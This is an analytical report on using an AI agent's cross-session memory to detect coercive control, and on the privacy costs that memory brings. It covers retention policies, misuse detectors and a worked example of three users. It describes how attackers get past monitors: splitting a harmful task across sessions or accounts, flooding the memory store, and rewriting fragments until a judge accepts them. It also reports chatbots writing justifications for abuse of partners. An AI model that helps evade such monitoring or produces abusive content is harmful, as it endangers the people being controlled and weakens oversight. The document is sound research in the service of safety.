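# Privacy costs of using an AI agent's memory to detect controlling behaviour

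## Controlling behaviour, delegated tasks and what an agent remembers

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of monitoring, isolating, restricting or intimidating another person that narrows their freedom, usually in a relationship or family. Much of it consists of small tasks, such as checking where someone is, watching what they spend, answering their messages or managing their phone. A user can delegate these tasks to an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as email, calendars, accounts and web search. The agent has little reason to refuse any one of these tasks on its own, but if it kept a history, it could judge them together. That history would be sensitive, because it would describe the user as a possible abuser and contain details about a partner who never agreed to have them stored.

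### A pattern rather than an incident

The idea of controlling behaviour took its present form in *Coercive Control*, a 2007 book by the American sociologist Evan Stark. According to Hanna's *Paradox of Progress* (2009), Stark moved the definition of abuse from specific acts of violence to an ongoing pattern of coercive and controlling behaviour, and argued that women in such relationships stand to lose their freedom and autonomy. In a later article on policing, Stark (2012) attributed the limited effect of the criminal justice response less to bad policing than to a "violent incident model", which focuses on assaults even though most victims seek help because of the ongoing pattern.

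Controlling behaviour may seem harmless to outsiders who see it only once or twice, according to *Coercive control*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The guide's examples include tracking a device's location, limiting access to bank cards and telling a partner who she may contact. Abusers often describe such behaviour as care or concern. The guide also cites a survey in which 42% of women who reported coercive control said their partner had threatened or abused them online or had used technology to control or stalk them. That figure covers phones, apps and trackers of every kind, with no separate count for AI.

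In England and Wales, section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it an offence to behave "repeatedly or continuously" in a controlling or coercive way towards someone with whom the offender is personally connected, if the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears, on at least two occasions, that the offender will use violence, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially harms their usual day-to-day activities. The connection can be a marriage, an engagement, an intimate relationship (past or present), a shared child or a family tie. The section does not define "controlling", but Procedures Online's *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, a safeguarding note, describes it as making a person subordinate or isolated, exploiting their resources,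 depriving them of independence and regulating their daily behaviour.

A list of delegated tasks can be evidence for only part of this offence. It can show that the behaviour was repeated, and it will often show that the two people are a couple. It will hardly ever show the effect, because the person who feels the fear or distress is not the one typing to the agent.

The accused has a defence if he believed he was acting in the other person's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. Once he has brought enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. He cannot use it for behaviour that made the other person fear violence. Someone caring for a relative could honestly rely on this defence, but an abuser could also raise it by presenting control as care. The court would then have to decide whether his behaviour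 was reasonable, which depends on facts about his partner's condition and wishes.

### Evidence that people use chatbots for control

There is little direct evidence. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report from Durham and Swansea universities on chatbots and violence against women and girls, reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 that addressed the subject, half of them about a single companion app. The researchers added reported cases and 15 expert interviews, but did not have time to interview victims safely. Where users abused other people, the report documents stalking, harassment and grooming. An American court convicted one man of stalking after he used chatbots to impersonate a woman and invite strangers to her home. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, told the researchers that chatbots gave harmful information about stalking when its staff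 tested them. When the report applies the phrase "coercive control" to chatbots, it mostly means companion apps that manipulate their own users, rather than users who control other people.

*Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises an experiment that Haesoo Kim of Cornell University and her collaborators prepared for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They wrote four speculative scenarios of AI-facilitated coercive control, including verbal abuse and the production of material for gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgement), and tested commercial AI products on them. Harm could escalate over repeated exchanges. Because the scenarios were invented, the study shows that such use is possible, but not how common it is.

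*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), a preprint still under peer review, reports refusal rates for a related problem. In December 2025 the researchers sent six chatbots 1,600 prompts each, all asking for a first-person message justifying some form of digital abuse: misuse of intimate images, tracking, persistent sexual harassment, or threats. Four systems refused fewer than 1% of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most, and Claude complied, with or without a warning, in only 3.4% of cases. The failures of these two systems clustered where the target was a partner. To isolate that effect, the researchers wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the woman was described as a wife or girlfriend, or as a stranger or acquaintance. In the two stricter systems, the partner version raised the rate of non-refusal 4.4-fold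 and 10.8-fold. The researchers had weighted the pairs towards scenarios that had already produced failures, so these multiples measure the label's effect only within that sample, not in ordinary use.

All of those prompts stated what the user was doing, but delegated tasks usually do not, so safeguards that rely on a clear statement have little evidence to act on. McGlynn and colleagues point out that content filters assess one message at a time, while the separate steps of a stalking campaign, such as finding out where someone works, may each be unobjectionable. They also note that the standing instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, are to assume good intent and to refuse certain prohibited activities only when the intent is clear.

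Agents make controlling behaviour harder to detect. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, describe damage done "through chains of individually plausible actions", such as storing notes on a person's vulnerabilities, drafting follow-ups and scheduling contact. They also stress that the right response depends on the user's role. A question about secrecy or dependency may call for refusal when it comes from a manipulator and for help when it comes from the person under pressure. Their benchmark of 110 prompts is split evenly between the two roles. In many of the prompts they print, the wording reveals the user's role, as when a user thinks someone is trying to isolate them and asks what to do next. The wording of a request to list last week's card payments does not reveal which role the user has.

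### Where an agent's history can sit

A session is one conversation or task run, and an agent without memory carries nothing from one session to the next. When Lyu and colleagues told a chatbot that its answer had been harmful, it acknowledged this within the conversation, but in fresh sessions 96–100% of the prompts that had succeeded before succeeded again. Any information that connects one week's task to the next has to be stored outside the session, and where it is stored largely determines who can read it and who can erase it.

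| Place | What it holds | Who can read it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The conversation so far, plus whatever the agent's tools return | The agent; the user sees the conversation but not always the tool results | It lapses with the session, though copies may survive elsewhere |
| Saved memories | Short facts, or a running summary of the user | The agent in later sessions; the user, in settings | The user |
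| Searchable past chats | Whole earlier conversations | The agent, when it searches; the user | The user, usually chat by chat |
| Provider logs | Copies on the company's servers | Authorised staff and company systems | The company; a user's deletion normally starts a countdown |
| Separate safety notes | Flags, scores or short summaries about risk | Company systems, and in some designs the agent | Mostly the company |

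The current context includes more than what the user types. To report a change in a partner's calendar, the agent has to read the calendar, so her appointments and the names of the people she is meeting enter the context even if the user never looks at them.

Persistent memory means anything the agent can read in a later session, which includes both saved memories and searchable past chats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer controls over it in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They revise these controls often, and the details here date from 2025. ChatGPT stored saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat did not delete the memory, and a user had to delete both to remove the information. Claude wrote a summary that the user could open and edit, and it could also search past chats. Gemini drew on past chats if the user left that setting on.

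Provider logs follow a different retention schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that clearing a deleted chat from their servers normally took 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons, including court orders. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default and could hold chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Providers do not necessarily examine the logs they keep. One technology company employee told McGlynn and colleagues that his firm treats what users type as private and, apart from scanning for child sexual abuse material, runs no classifiers on it to detect violations.

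Safety notes are the stored records that users see least. Anthropic's retention policy allowed it to keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems had flagged a breach of its rules, and to keep the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. Neither appears among the memories that a user can edit. OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short, time-limited notes that inform later ChatGPT conversations, are another example of safety notes.

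The table leaves out two cases. An agent leaves traces in the tools it uses, such as a spreadsheet of payments, a standing calendar alert or a message in a sent folder, and wiping its memory does not delete them. An agent that runs wholly on the user's own machine, like the one Tan and colleagues tested, need not produce a provider log, in which case the user may hold the only copy.

The affected person (the partner or relative whom the tasks concern) has no settings page in any of these places. Information about her calendar, spending and movements is stored in someone else's account.

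### Three users with overlapping requests

Suppose that over eight weeks a man, the controlling user, gives an agent five tasks about the woman he lives with. He wants to know where she is, what she spends and whom she sees, but he doesn't tell the agent this. Another man, the carer, makes the same five requests about his wife, who has early dementia. A third user, the survivor, has a partner who abuses her. She keeps a dated log of incidents and regularly checks who has signed in to her accounts, and some of her other tasks resemble the two men's.

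| Week | What the controlling user asks for | Why the carer asks for the same | The survivor's nearest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An alert when his partner's calendar changes | She has missed two hospital appointments | An alert when someone else edits her calendar |
| 2 | A weekly list of her card spending | She has paid the same bill twice | A weekly list of joint-card payments she did not make |
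| 4 | A move of her phone onto his plan | She no longer keeps up with the contract | A move of her phone off her partner's plan |
| 6 | A message declining her sister's invitation | Large gatherings now confuse her | A message declining an invitation from his family |
| 8 | A note of the evenings she comes home late | She has got lost on the way back | A dated note of the evenings he comes home and threatens her |

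An agent would learn almost nothing from any one of these requests alone in its session, but it would learn more from all five together because they involve monitoring, money, dependence and isolation, which is roughly what the safeguarding definition of "controlling" covers. However, the controlling user and the carer made identical requests, so remembering more of their tasks would not help the agent tell them apart.

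The two men differ in whether she has a diagnosis, whether she knows about the arrangement and agreed to it, and what happens when she objects. None of this appears in the tasks, so an agent would have to learn it from the user, who can lie, or from her messages and medical appointments, which are more intimate than anything in the table. Even a confirmed diagnosis would not rule out coercive control, since eSafety gives the abuse of an elderly person by a family member who cares for them as an example of it.

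The survivor's case differs because most of her tasks protect her own accounts and phone. To recognise this, a detector would have to identify whose calendar or phone plan each request concerned. If it kept only a count of tasks about a partner's movements, her log of his evenings would make her look controlling. Keeping enough detail to distinguish her from a controlling user would mean storing her evidence of the abuse, and perhaps signs that she is preparing to leave, in an account that her partner may be able to open. A detailed history of a controlling user's requests is also dangerous, because he can read his own saved memories and use them as a record of his partner's movements.

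So the facts that would distinguish the three users are also the ones that could do the most harm if the wrong person read them. What must an agent keep to tell these users apart, and who else could then read it?

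## How separate tasks are joined into a pattern

Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem. An attacker who expects an agent to refuse to build a phishing kit (a fake login page, plus an email that lures people to it) can ask for the parts one at a time, each in a fresh session. Cross-session detection counters this by judging a user's tasks together, across sessions. The systems differ in what they keep, but most link sessions, extract signals from each one, store the signals, combine them, compare the result with a threshold and act. Their designers had attackers in mind, so applying them to coercive control takes some guesswork.

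### From a harmless task to a flag

A provider can usually link sessions through the user's account. Isak and Dressman (2026) use the user ID in *Magnet*, a detector for misuse spread over many sessions, but concede that an attacker could evade it by opening more accounts. They suggest payment methods, device fingerprints and IP addresses as links that are harder to evade. These would be a bad choice in a shared home, since couples often share an internet connection and a joint card. A detector that relied on either could merge the controlling user's sessions with his partner's, and attribute her searches for a refuge to him or his tracking requests to her.

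Detecting control also requires linking tasks to a second person. Tasks about "my wife", "Anna" and "her" form a pattern only if the detector can tell that they concern the same woman. It would have to create an entry for the affected person, who may have no account with the company, and attach the user's requests to it. An agent with access to the user's contacts, calendar and email could do this easily. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that take ongoing responsibility across whichever apps the user connects.

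Next, a language model extracts signals from each session. Magnet gives the model only the assistant's outputs, because a user can disguise a request more easily than what the agent produced. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, uses incoming messages instead, since these show the user's aim before any harm occurs. In a family, the choice affects whose privacy suffers more. The controlling user's message is one line asking for a family member's card payments from last week, while the agent's output lists the payments, including those to her pharmacy and solicitor.

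The extracted signal is new personal data. "Monitors partner's spending" is an inference about him, and it implies that she may be a victim of abuse. According to the UK government's statutory guidance on the offence, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), victims may be unaware of the abuse or not ready to acknowledge it, so a company could reach that conclusion before she does.

This inference would disappear with the session unless it were stored. Storing it creates a risk record, which is whatever the detector keeps about a user. Because each task looks harmless when it arrives, recording can't begin only after a suspicious one. The detector has to keep something about everyone who asks for an alert on a partner's calendar, including the many who have ordinary reasons.

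Combining the stored signals produces a claim that no single session supports. This is not improper in principle, and the UK government's guidance tells police to do the same. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes the offence, adds in its own guidance that the acts need not be of the same kind. But police officers normally start from a report or a call-out and can speak to both people, whereas a detector starts from the tasks one person gave the agent.

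Some systems combine signals by asking a language model for a verdict on the history, while others calculate a score. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) score each request for suspicion, group similar requests from many accounts into clusters, and add up the highest scores in each cluster, so that several moderate scores can trigger a review. This makes sense against an attacker who spreads one job over fifty accounts. If the method were applied to families, it would group the carer's requests with those of strangers who control their partners, and the strangers' scores could trigger a review of his requests.

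The system then flags users who reach a threshold. Users below it still have a partial result on file, and a company could flag them later by lowering the threshold, without collecting any new data.

What happens after a flag depends on the provider. The agent might refuse the next task, or ask a question first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for threats of violence, in which automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained staff assess it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI may then ban the user and close their other accounts, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal. If a provider handled suspected control this way, the record would also include a reviewer's assessment and perhaps an appeal in which a carer explains his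 wife's illness to a company she has never dealt with.

Staff do not have to see the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for business customers that looks for patterns across interactions and shows OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Hiding the conversations would protect many of the affected person's details. It would do less for a wrongly flagged user, because an alert labelled "coercive control, high severity" is damaging even without the conversations.

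### Four ways to store the history

Most of the privacy cost depends on the form in which the detector stores what it has seen. The existing systems use four forms.

| Design | What the detector keeps | What this contains about the affected person | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Every message, reread at each check | Everything the user typed about her, plus her own data if outputs are included | The oldest messages, once the log outgrows what the model can read |
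| Compressed history | The few dozen messages that look most suspicious | The most intrusive requests, word for word | Ordinary messages that might explain them |
| Inventory of components | A row of ones and zeros | No details, but each 1 implies that the user did something to her | Dates, repetition, reasons, and whom each task concerned |
| Written notes | A few sentences | Whatever the model that wrote them judged relevant | Everything else |

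Azarafrooz calls the full-transcript design a Full-Log Correlator. It puts every incoming message in chronological order and gives the whole log to a language model at once. If the provider keeps logs anyway, the only new record is the verdict. But the design can only find what is still in the logs. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says deleted chats are usually removed within 30 days. If a controlling user deleted each chat on the day he made it, at most three of his five tasks would still be on the servers by week 8.

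So a company that relies on rereading has a reason to keep transcripts longer. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was requiring data logs, which the company described as essential for catching attacks that "span multiple requests". Anthropic has since moved to relax this for some business customers. But Azarafrooz found that longer logs made detection worse even when they fitted easily within the model's limit, and he warns that messages that are harmless individually can combine into an instruction to the model reading them.

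A system can use a compressed history instead of the long log. Azarafrooz's version, the Coreset Memory Reader, holds a fixed number of messages, 50 by default, and uses a ranking rule to choose which ones to keep. Isak and Dressman built a comparison version that keeps 20. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how close the message is to descriptions of known attacks, and sends the 20 closest matches to a language model for a verdict.

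This would be unfortunate for the carer. It would keep "Which evenings did she come home late?", which is close to a description of monitoring, but drop "Book her in at the memory clinic", the best evidence that his reasons are innocent, because that is close to nothing on the list. The model would then have to judge him by his 20 worst-sounding requests. Repeated requests could also push out the rest. Isak and Dressman showed that an attacker can do this by flooding the store with copies of one message, and a weekly request for card payments might do the same by accident. After 20 weeks, near-identical requests could fill every place. Brown and colleagues remove duplicates from their store, which would help where the wording is identical.

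### Magnet's inventory, worked through

Magnet stores much less. It starts with a list, C, of harmful capabilities, which experts write in advance and sort into categories of attack. Phishing, for instance, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and returns a binary vector, vⱼ, with one place for each item on the list. A place holds 1 if session j produced that component and 0 if it did not. The detector then joins the vectors with a bitwise OR:

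V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

A place in V is 1 if it was 1 in any session. If a category requires R components and V contains k of them, the detector flags the user once k/R reaches a fraction the operator chooses. Isak and Dressman like this method partly because the result is easy to explain, namely that the user has acquired k of the R components of a named attack.

They tested Magnet on phishing kits and petrol bombs. To see how it would handle control, suppose that an expert wrote a list of six tactics, loosely based on the government's guidance:

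1. monitoring movements or contacts
2. monitoring or restricting spending
3. taking over a phone or account
4. cutting off family or friends
5. controlling access to medical care
6. threatening or punishing

Suppose also that the detector flags anyone who matches at least two thirds of the list, which is four of the six items. The controlling user's five tasks would give the following result.

| Week | What the agent produced | vⱼ | V so far |
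|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An alert on his partner's calendar | 100000 | 100000 |
| 2 | A weekly list of her card spending | 010000 | 110000 |
| 4 | A transfer of her phone to his plan | 001000 | 111000 |
| 6 | A message declining her sister's invitation | 000100 | 111100 |
| 8 | A note of the evenings she came home late | 100000 | 111100 |

The detector flags him in week 6. No session contained more than one tactic, so a detector that required two or more in one session would not have flagged him.

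The carer makes the same five requests and also reaches 111100 in week 6. In week 7 he may well ask the agent to move his wife's hospital appointment to a day when he can go with her, since she has already missed two. The government's list of abusive behaviours includes refusing to let a victim attend appointments alone, so the model could reasonably put a 1 in the fifth place. His V would then be 111110, with five of the six components present, one more than for the man who is actually controlling his partner.

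The survivor's result depends on how accurately the model identifies whose affairs each task concerns. An accurate model would give her 110000, counting the card payments her partner made and the log of his evenings. A less accurate one might also count the phone she moved off his plan and the invitation from his family that she declined, which would give her 111100 and cause her to be flagged.

An OR can also never turn a 1 back into a 0. Isak and Dressman chose it for that reason. Harmless sessions change nothing, so an attacker can't use them to bury the evidence. But an innocent user can't clear a 1 either. If the carer later uploads a document that gives him legal authority over his wife's finances, the second place stays at 1.

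Old entries also count as much as new ones. According to the UK government's guidance, two incidents ten years apart are unlikely to amount to repeated or continuous behaviour, but V would look the same as if they had happened in the same week. Because nothing leaves the inventory, people move closer to the threshold just by using the agent for a long time. Suppose an innocent user has a 1% chance each week of wrongly triggering each of the six tactics, independently of the others. After eight weeks, the chance that he has reached four is about 1 in 2,100. After two years it is about 64%. Real errors wouldn't be independent and the 1% is invented, but the risk would grow over time without either assumption. A design could make entries expire, but it would then have to store their dates.

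The OR discards repetition as well. The controlling user's request in week 8 was his second act of monitoring, but it left V unchanged. There is some evidence that repetition carries information. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations for risk factors for psychological harm. Detections tended to recur in the next reply and to appear alongside other risk factors, and the paper treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm. However, consecutive replies often concern the same subject, so a detector that misread one could easily misread the next, and the data don't show whether detections recur across sessions weeks apart. Adding the vectors instead would preserve the count, but it would give the controlling user 211100 and the carer 211110, so the carer would still look more controlling.

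Finally, V combines all of a user's tasks, regardless of whom they affect. A woman who checks her young son's location, puts his phone on the family plan, reviews her elderly mother's card payments and declines a party invitation on her husband's behalf would have a V of 111100, though these are ordinary tasks involving three different people. Keeping a separate inventory for each person would solve this, but the provider would then hold a record about each of them, listing what someone else may have done to them.

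### Written notes and OpenAI's safety summaries

A short written note can record who did what to whom and why, which a row of ones and zeros can't. The best-known example is the safety summaries described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes these summaries, which are meant to record facts from earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI says they are narrow in scope, kept only for a limited time, and used by ChatGPT only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory.

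A worrying remark in one conversation can change how ChatGPT responds to an ordinary-looking request in a later one. The model may refuse to give certain details, try to calm the situation or suggest a safer alternative. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context it should cover and how long the model should use it.

In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say how long the "limited time" is or whether users can see, correct or delete the notes about them, and it doesn't appear to have published either detail since. Without a published retention period, outsiders can't tell whether a summary would be kept long enough to connect a task in week 1 with one in week 8.

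It's also unclear whether the system would ever write a note about control. OpenAI says it currently covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and might later cover biology and cyber safety. Coercive control is a form of harm to others, but the company says it focused on "acute scenarios", and a request for a partner's card payments is hardly acute.

If OpenAI extended the summaries to control, a note on the carer might read: "User monitors his wife's calendar and spending and has declined an invitation for her. He says she has dementia." That would be fairer to him than 111110, but it would put his wife's diagnosis in a safety file about him, and the controlling user could get the same note by lying. Accuracy would be very important, because a note that confused who was monitoring whom would record the survivor as the abuser. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out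 of 5 for factuality and 4.93 for relevance, and the company did not describe the errors.

### Why lists suit phishing better than control

In phishing, each completed task adds to the harm. In Isak and Dressman's test case, the agent finds a target's email address, copies the login page of the target's organisation, drafts a password-reset email, removes the "demo" label and inserts the link. Together these give the user a working phishing kit, and half of them get him part of the way there. The user also keeps what he has made, so it is right that the inventory never shrinks.

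Control doesn't work this way, because people can stop using any of the six tactics. A calendar alert that the user cancelled in March gives him no power in June. The number of tactics also doesn't show how close someone is to abuse. A person can terrify a partner with threats alone, while a devoted husband can match five of the six. The Crown Prosecution Service warns that suspects often tailor their behaviour to the victim, so a fixed list would miss some of the worst cases. Isak and Dressman acknowledge the same limit for attacks that no expert has broken down in advance.

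Consent makes the biggest difference between detecting phishing and detecting controlling behaviour. It matters for phishing too, since companies hire security testers to send fake emails to their own staff, and a tester's tasks would look like a criminal's. But those cases are fairly unusual, and a tester can produce a contract. In families, innocent versions of the same tasks are very common. Couples share calendars, one partner often handles the money, and each declines invitations for the other.

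Azarafrooz says of his own test data that detection across sessions is meaningless without a policy that defines a violation, so he wrote seven policies, one for each type of agent. An office assistant, for example, may summarise mail and calendars but must not send passwords outside the company. The equivalent for a couple would be a statement of what one partner has agreed to let the other do. Hardly any couple has written one, and the partner who agreed can change their mind on any day.

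The user's explanation is unreliable because abusers often present control as care. If a detector relied on such explanations, it would clear controlling users. Magnet ignores them, so it would flag people who are providing care.

Prosecutors look for signs that one partner's decisions have become rules and that the victim faces consequences for breaking them. The Crown Prosecution Service takes this description of what can happen in an abusive relationship from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. An agent may see the decision, for example when it declines the sister's invitation, but it will rarely see what happens at home if the victim goes anyway.

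One recorded "yes" from her would not settle the matter either. According to UK government guidance, a person may lack the capacity to decide on complex finances and still be able to choose what to buy at the local shop. The carer might be right to check his wife's bills but wrong to turn down her sister for her. A detector would therefore need a dated answer from her for each kind of task. It would have to get those answers from her directly, because the controlling user already has the agent answering messages on his partner's behalf.

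## What a stored history adds to detection

The clearest evidence that a stored history helps comes from cybersecurity. Isak and Dressman found that Magnet caught far more attacks than a detector that kept nothing between sessions. However, none of those attacks involved controlling a partner. Chatbots also mishandle abuse that a user describes in a single message, where a history would add nothing.

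### Magnet against a detector with no history

Isak and Dressman gave three detectors the same 336 scenarios. Some were attacks in which a user collected the parts of a phishing kit or a petrol bomb over several sessions. The others came from WildChat-1M, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from attacks that had failed. The first detector judged each session alone, the second used a compressed history of 20 messages, and the third was Magnet's inventory. All three used the same language model to make their judgements.

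Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that raises few false alarms but misses most attacks therefore gets a poor F1.

| Detector | What it keeps between sessions | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
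| Session by session | Nothing | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Compressed history | The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | A row of ones and zeros | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

The counts are inferred. Isak and Dressman call the set balanced, and an even split of 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios reproduces their percentages. Magnet's precision in the table also assumes this split.

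On these figures, Magnet caught 51 more attacks than the session-by-session detector and raised three more false alarms. That is a large gain, although Magnet still missed a quarter of the attacks. The form of the history mattered much less, since Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector using the compressed history.

A difference that small could be due to chance. In a second experiment, Isak and Dressman took 100 attacks, copied the messages from one session up to 25 times, and measured recall again. Copies should not change Magnet's inventory, yet its recall varied between 62% and 73%, so the language model must have read some sessions differently. The compressed history had a recall of 59% without copies and 71% with 15 copies, but only 44% with 20, which is also the number of messages it can hold.

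This is fairly good news for privacy, because the inventory contains none of the user's messages, and the detector that used it did at least as well as the one that kept 20 of them word for word. Nothing in this experiment suggests that a company needs to keep the messages to catch someone building a phishing kit. Controlling behaviour is harder to identify without them, because the messages may contain the only sign that a user is a carer.

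The detectors also performed well when Isak and Dressman mixed more harmless sessions into the attacks. This matters for a household agent, which might spend most of its time on recipes and train tickets and very little on a partner's calendar.

But the innocent scenarios were much easier to distinguish from misuse than the carer's case is. Someone asking ChatGPT about homework doesn't produce the parts of a phishing kit, whereas the carer produces every item that the controlling user does. A fairer comparison would have included security testers who build phishing kits with permission, but Isak and Dressman don't report including any.

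The failed attacks are closer to the successful ones, but the line between the two is a convention, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge. They counted an attack as successful if the user obtained at least half of the items on a checklist, such as a working login form. A user with slightly less than half a phishing kit was therefore in the innocent group, and flagging him counted as an error. The line would be even harder to draw for controlling behaviour.

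The attackers in the experiment also used only one account and didn't change their behaviour to avoid detection. The precision figures depend on half the scenarios being attacks, a far higher share than any provider would find among its users.

### FragBench and its higher scores

In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) report even better results on 24 cyber campaigns, which they reconstructed from public reports by companies such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They split each campaign into fragments, had an agent carry these out in a sealed test environment, and recorded what its tools did.

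Their detector turns these records into a graph. Each tool call or result is a point, and the detector draws a line between two points if they are related, for example because one followed the other in the same session or both mention the same file. A classifier then uses information about each point and its neighbours to estimate whether the point belongs to an attack. In a household, the partner's calendar or bank card would take the place of the shared file, and the detector would draw the same lines for the carer as for the controlling user.

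Mehta and colleagues tested seven classifiers that used a history, and their overall F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. A safety judge that saw one prompt at a time did little better than chance, but the researchers had rewritten the fragments until the judge accepted them. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker can get past a check on single prompts. It doesn't measure how much a history would add for users who haven't optimised their requests this way. A controlling user has no need to, because his requests already look ordinary.

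It is also unclear how much the classifiers relied on connections between sessions. Three of the five kinds of line only join events within the same session, and Mehta and colleagues don't report scores without the other two.

The innocent records are also a problem because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them as if an agent had done the work, while the attack records came from an agent that really used the tools. A classifier might therefore have learned partly to distinguish invented records from real ones. Mehta and colleagues found that their first innocent records were almost trivial to separate from the attacks, so they tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on features such as length. They acknowledge that other differences may remain.

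The training data also included other versions of the same campaigns, so the scores measure how well the classifiers detect variations on a known attack. That ability is less useful against an abuser who adapts his behaviour to one particular woman.

Results for individual campaigns were much worse than the overall scores. The best classifier's F1 ranged from 0.81 down to 0.06 for a campaign with only 16 fragments. Mehta and colleagues tested each campaign against all the innocent events, so small campaigns had fewer real detections but the same false alarms as large ones. Even if the classifier caught every event in the 16-fragment campaign, only about 3% of the events it flagged would have been real. Its accuracy was still 95%, because nearly all the events were innocent and it classified most of them correctly. Five requests in eight weeks would look more like this small campaign than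 the large ones.

These scores also apply to single events, while a provider would have to decide about a person. To score a linked series of events, Mehta and colleagues take the highest score of any event in it. The accuracy figure for the smallest campaign implies that the best classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of innocent events. If those errors were independent, an innocent user with 20 events would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag. Errors would tend to cluster in practice, lowering that chance, but a classifier that scores very well on single events can still be inaccurate about people.

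### OpenAI's figures for safety summaries

OpenAI has tested stored notes on a subject closer to domestic abuse. In internal evaluations of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, its May 2026 updates improved safe responses across separate conversations by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The evaluations used conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations.

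OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so these percentages are hard to interpret. A 52% improvement could be an increase from 10% to 15.2%, which would leave most of the dangerous cases unsolved, or from 60% to 91.2%.

The figures also don't separate the effect of the summaries from the effect of training. In the same set of updates, OpenAI introduced the summaries and trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully. Safe responses also rose in long single conversations, by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others, even though the earlier messages were already in the conversation and the model didn't need a summary from another one. A fair test of the summaries would compare the newly trained model with and without them on the same high-risk cases.

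OpenAI made that comparison for everyday chats and found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without summaries. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT wrongly suspects people. Very few everyday chats resemble the carer's requests, so ChatGPT could treat most carers with suspicion without changing the average preference much.

The average factuality score, 4.34 out of 5 across more than 4,000 evaluations, has a similar weakness. It could reflect small slips in most notes or, if the scale starts at 1, the lowest mark for about one note in six and perfect marks for the rest. A small slip might be the wrong date for a hospital appointment, whereas a serious error could reverse who was monitoring whom.

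OpenAI ran all these tests itself. Its announcement doesn't include the test conversations, which outside researchers would need to repeat the work.

### Failures within a single message

A stored history can help only if the agent lacks information it would use. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, the chatbots already had the information they needed, because each prompt described the abuse openly. Yet even the two stricter systems, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes wrote the message justifying the abuse, usually when the woman was the user's partner.

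Of the 54 prompts that Claude failed to refuse, 37 concerned tracking or monitoring, 30 described the couple as married or living together, and only one described a stranger. In 43 of the 54 cases, Claude included a warning with the justification, so it had apparently already detected a problem. A note about the same problem from an earlier session might not have changed its answer.

ChatGPT's results give another reason for doubt. It complied with 9 of the 400 prompts in which the woman had clearly told the man to stop, but with 36 of the 400 in which she had taken defensive action, such as blocking him, reporting him or consulting a lawyer. Among the defensive-action prompts about couples in long-term relationships, it complied with 21 of 80. When Lyu and colleagues sent the prompts it had complied with a second time, it complied again with nearly all of them, so few of these failures were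 one-offs. They didn't retest the prompts it had refused, so repeating the whole test could find more failures. An agent with memory might recall in week 8 that the user's partner had blocked him in week 3, but ChatGPT sometimes complied even with that kind of fact in the prompt itself.

A short instruction worked much better, and it involved storing no information about anyone. In a preamble of 60 to 80 words before each scenario, Lyu and colleagues told the six systems that the request was being evaluated under the EU directive on violence against women and that material supporting digital abuse would count as harmful. The systems, including the four that had refused almost nothing before, then refused 1,918 of 1,920 prompts.

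This result has two limits. The test contained no innocent requests, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the preamble would also make the systems refuse the carer. And every prompt stated what the man was doing. A request for last week's card payments contains no such statement, so the preamble might have no effect, or it might make the agent suspicious of anyone who asks about a partner's spending.

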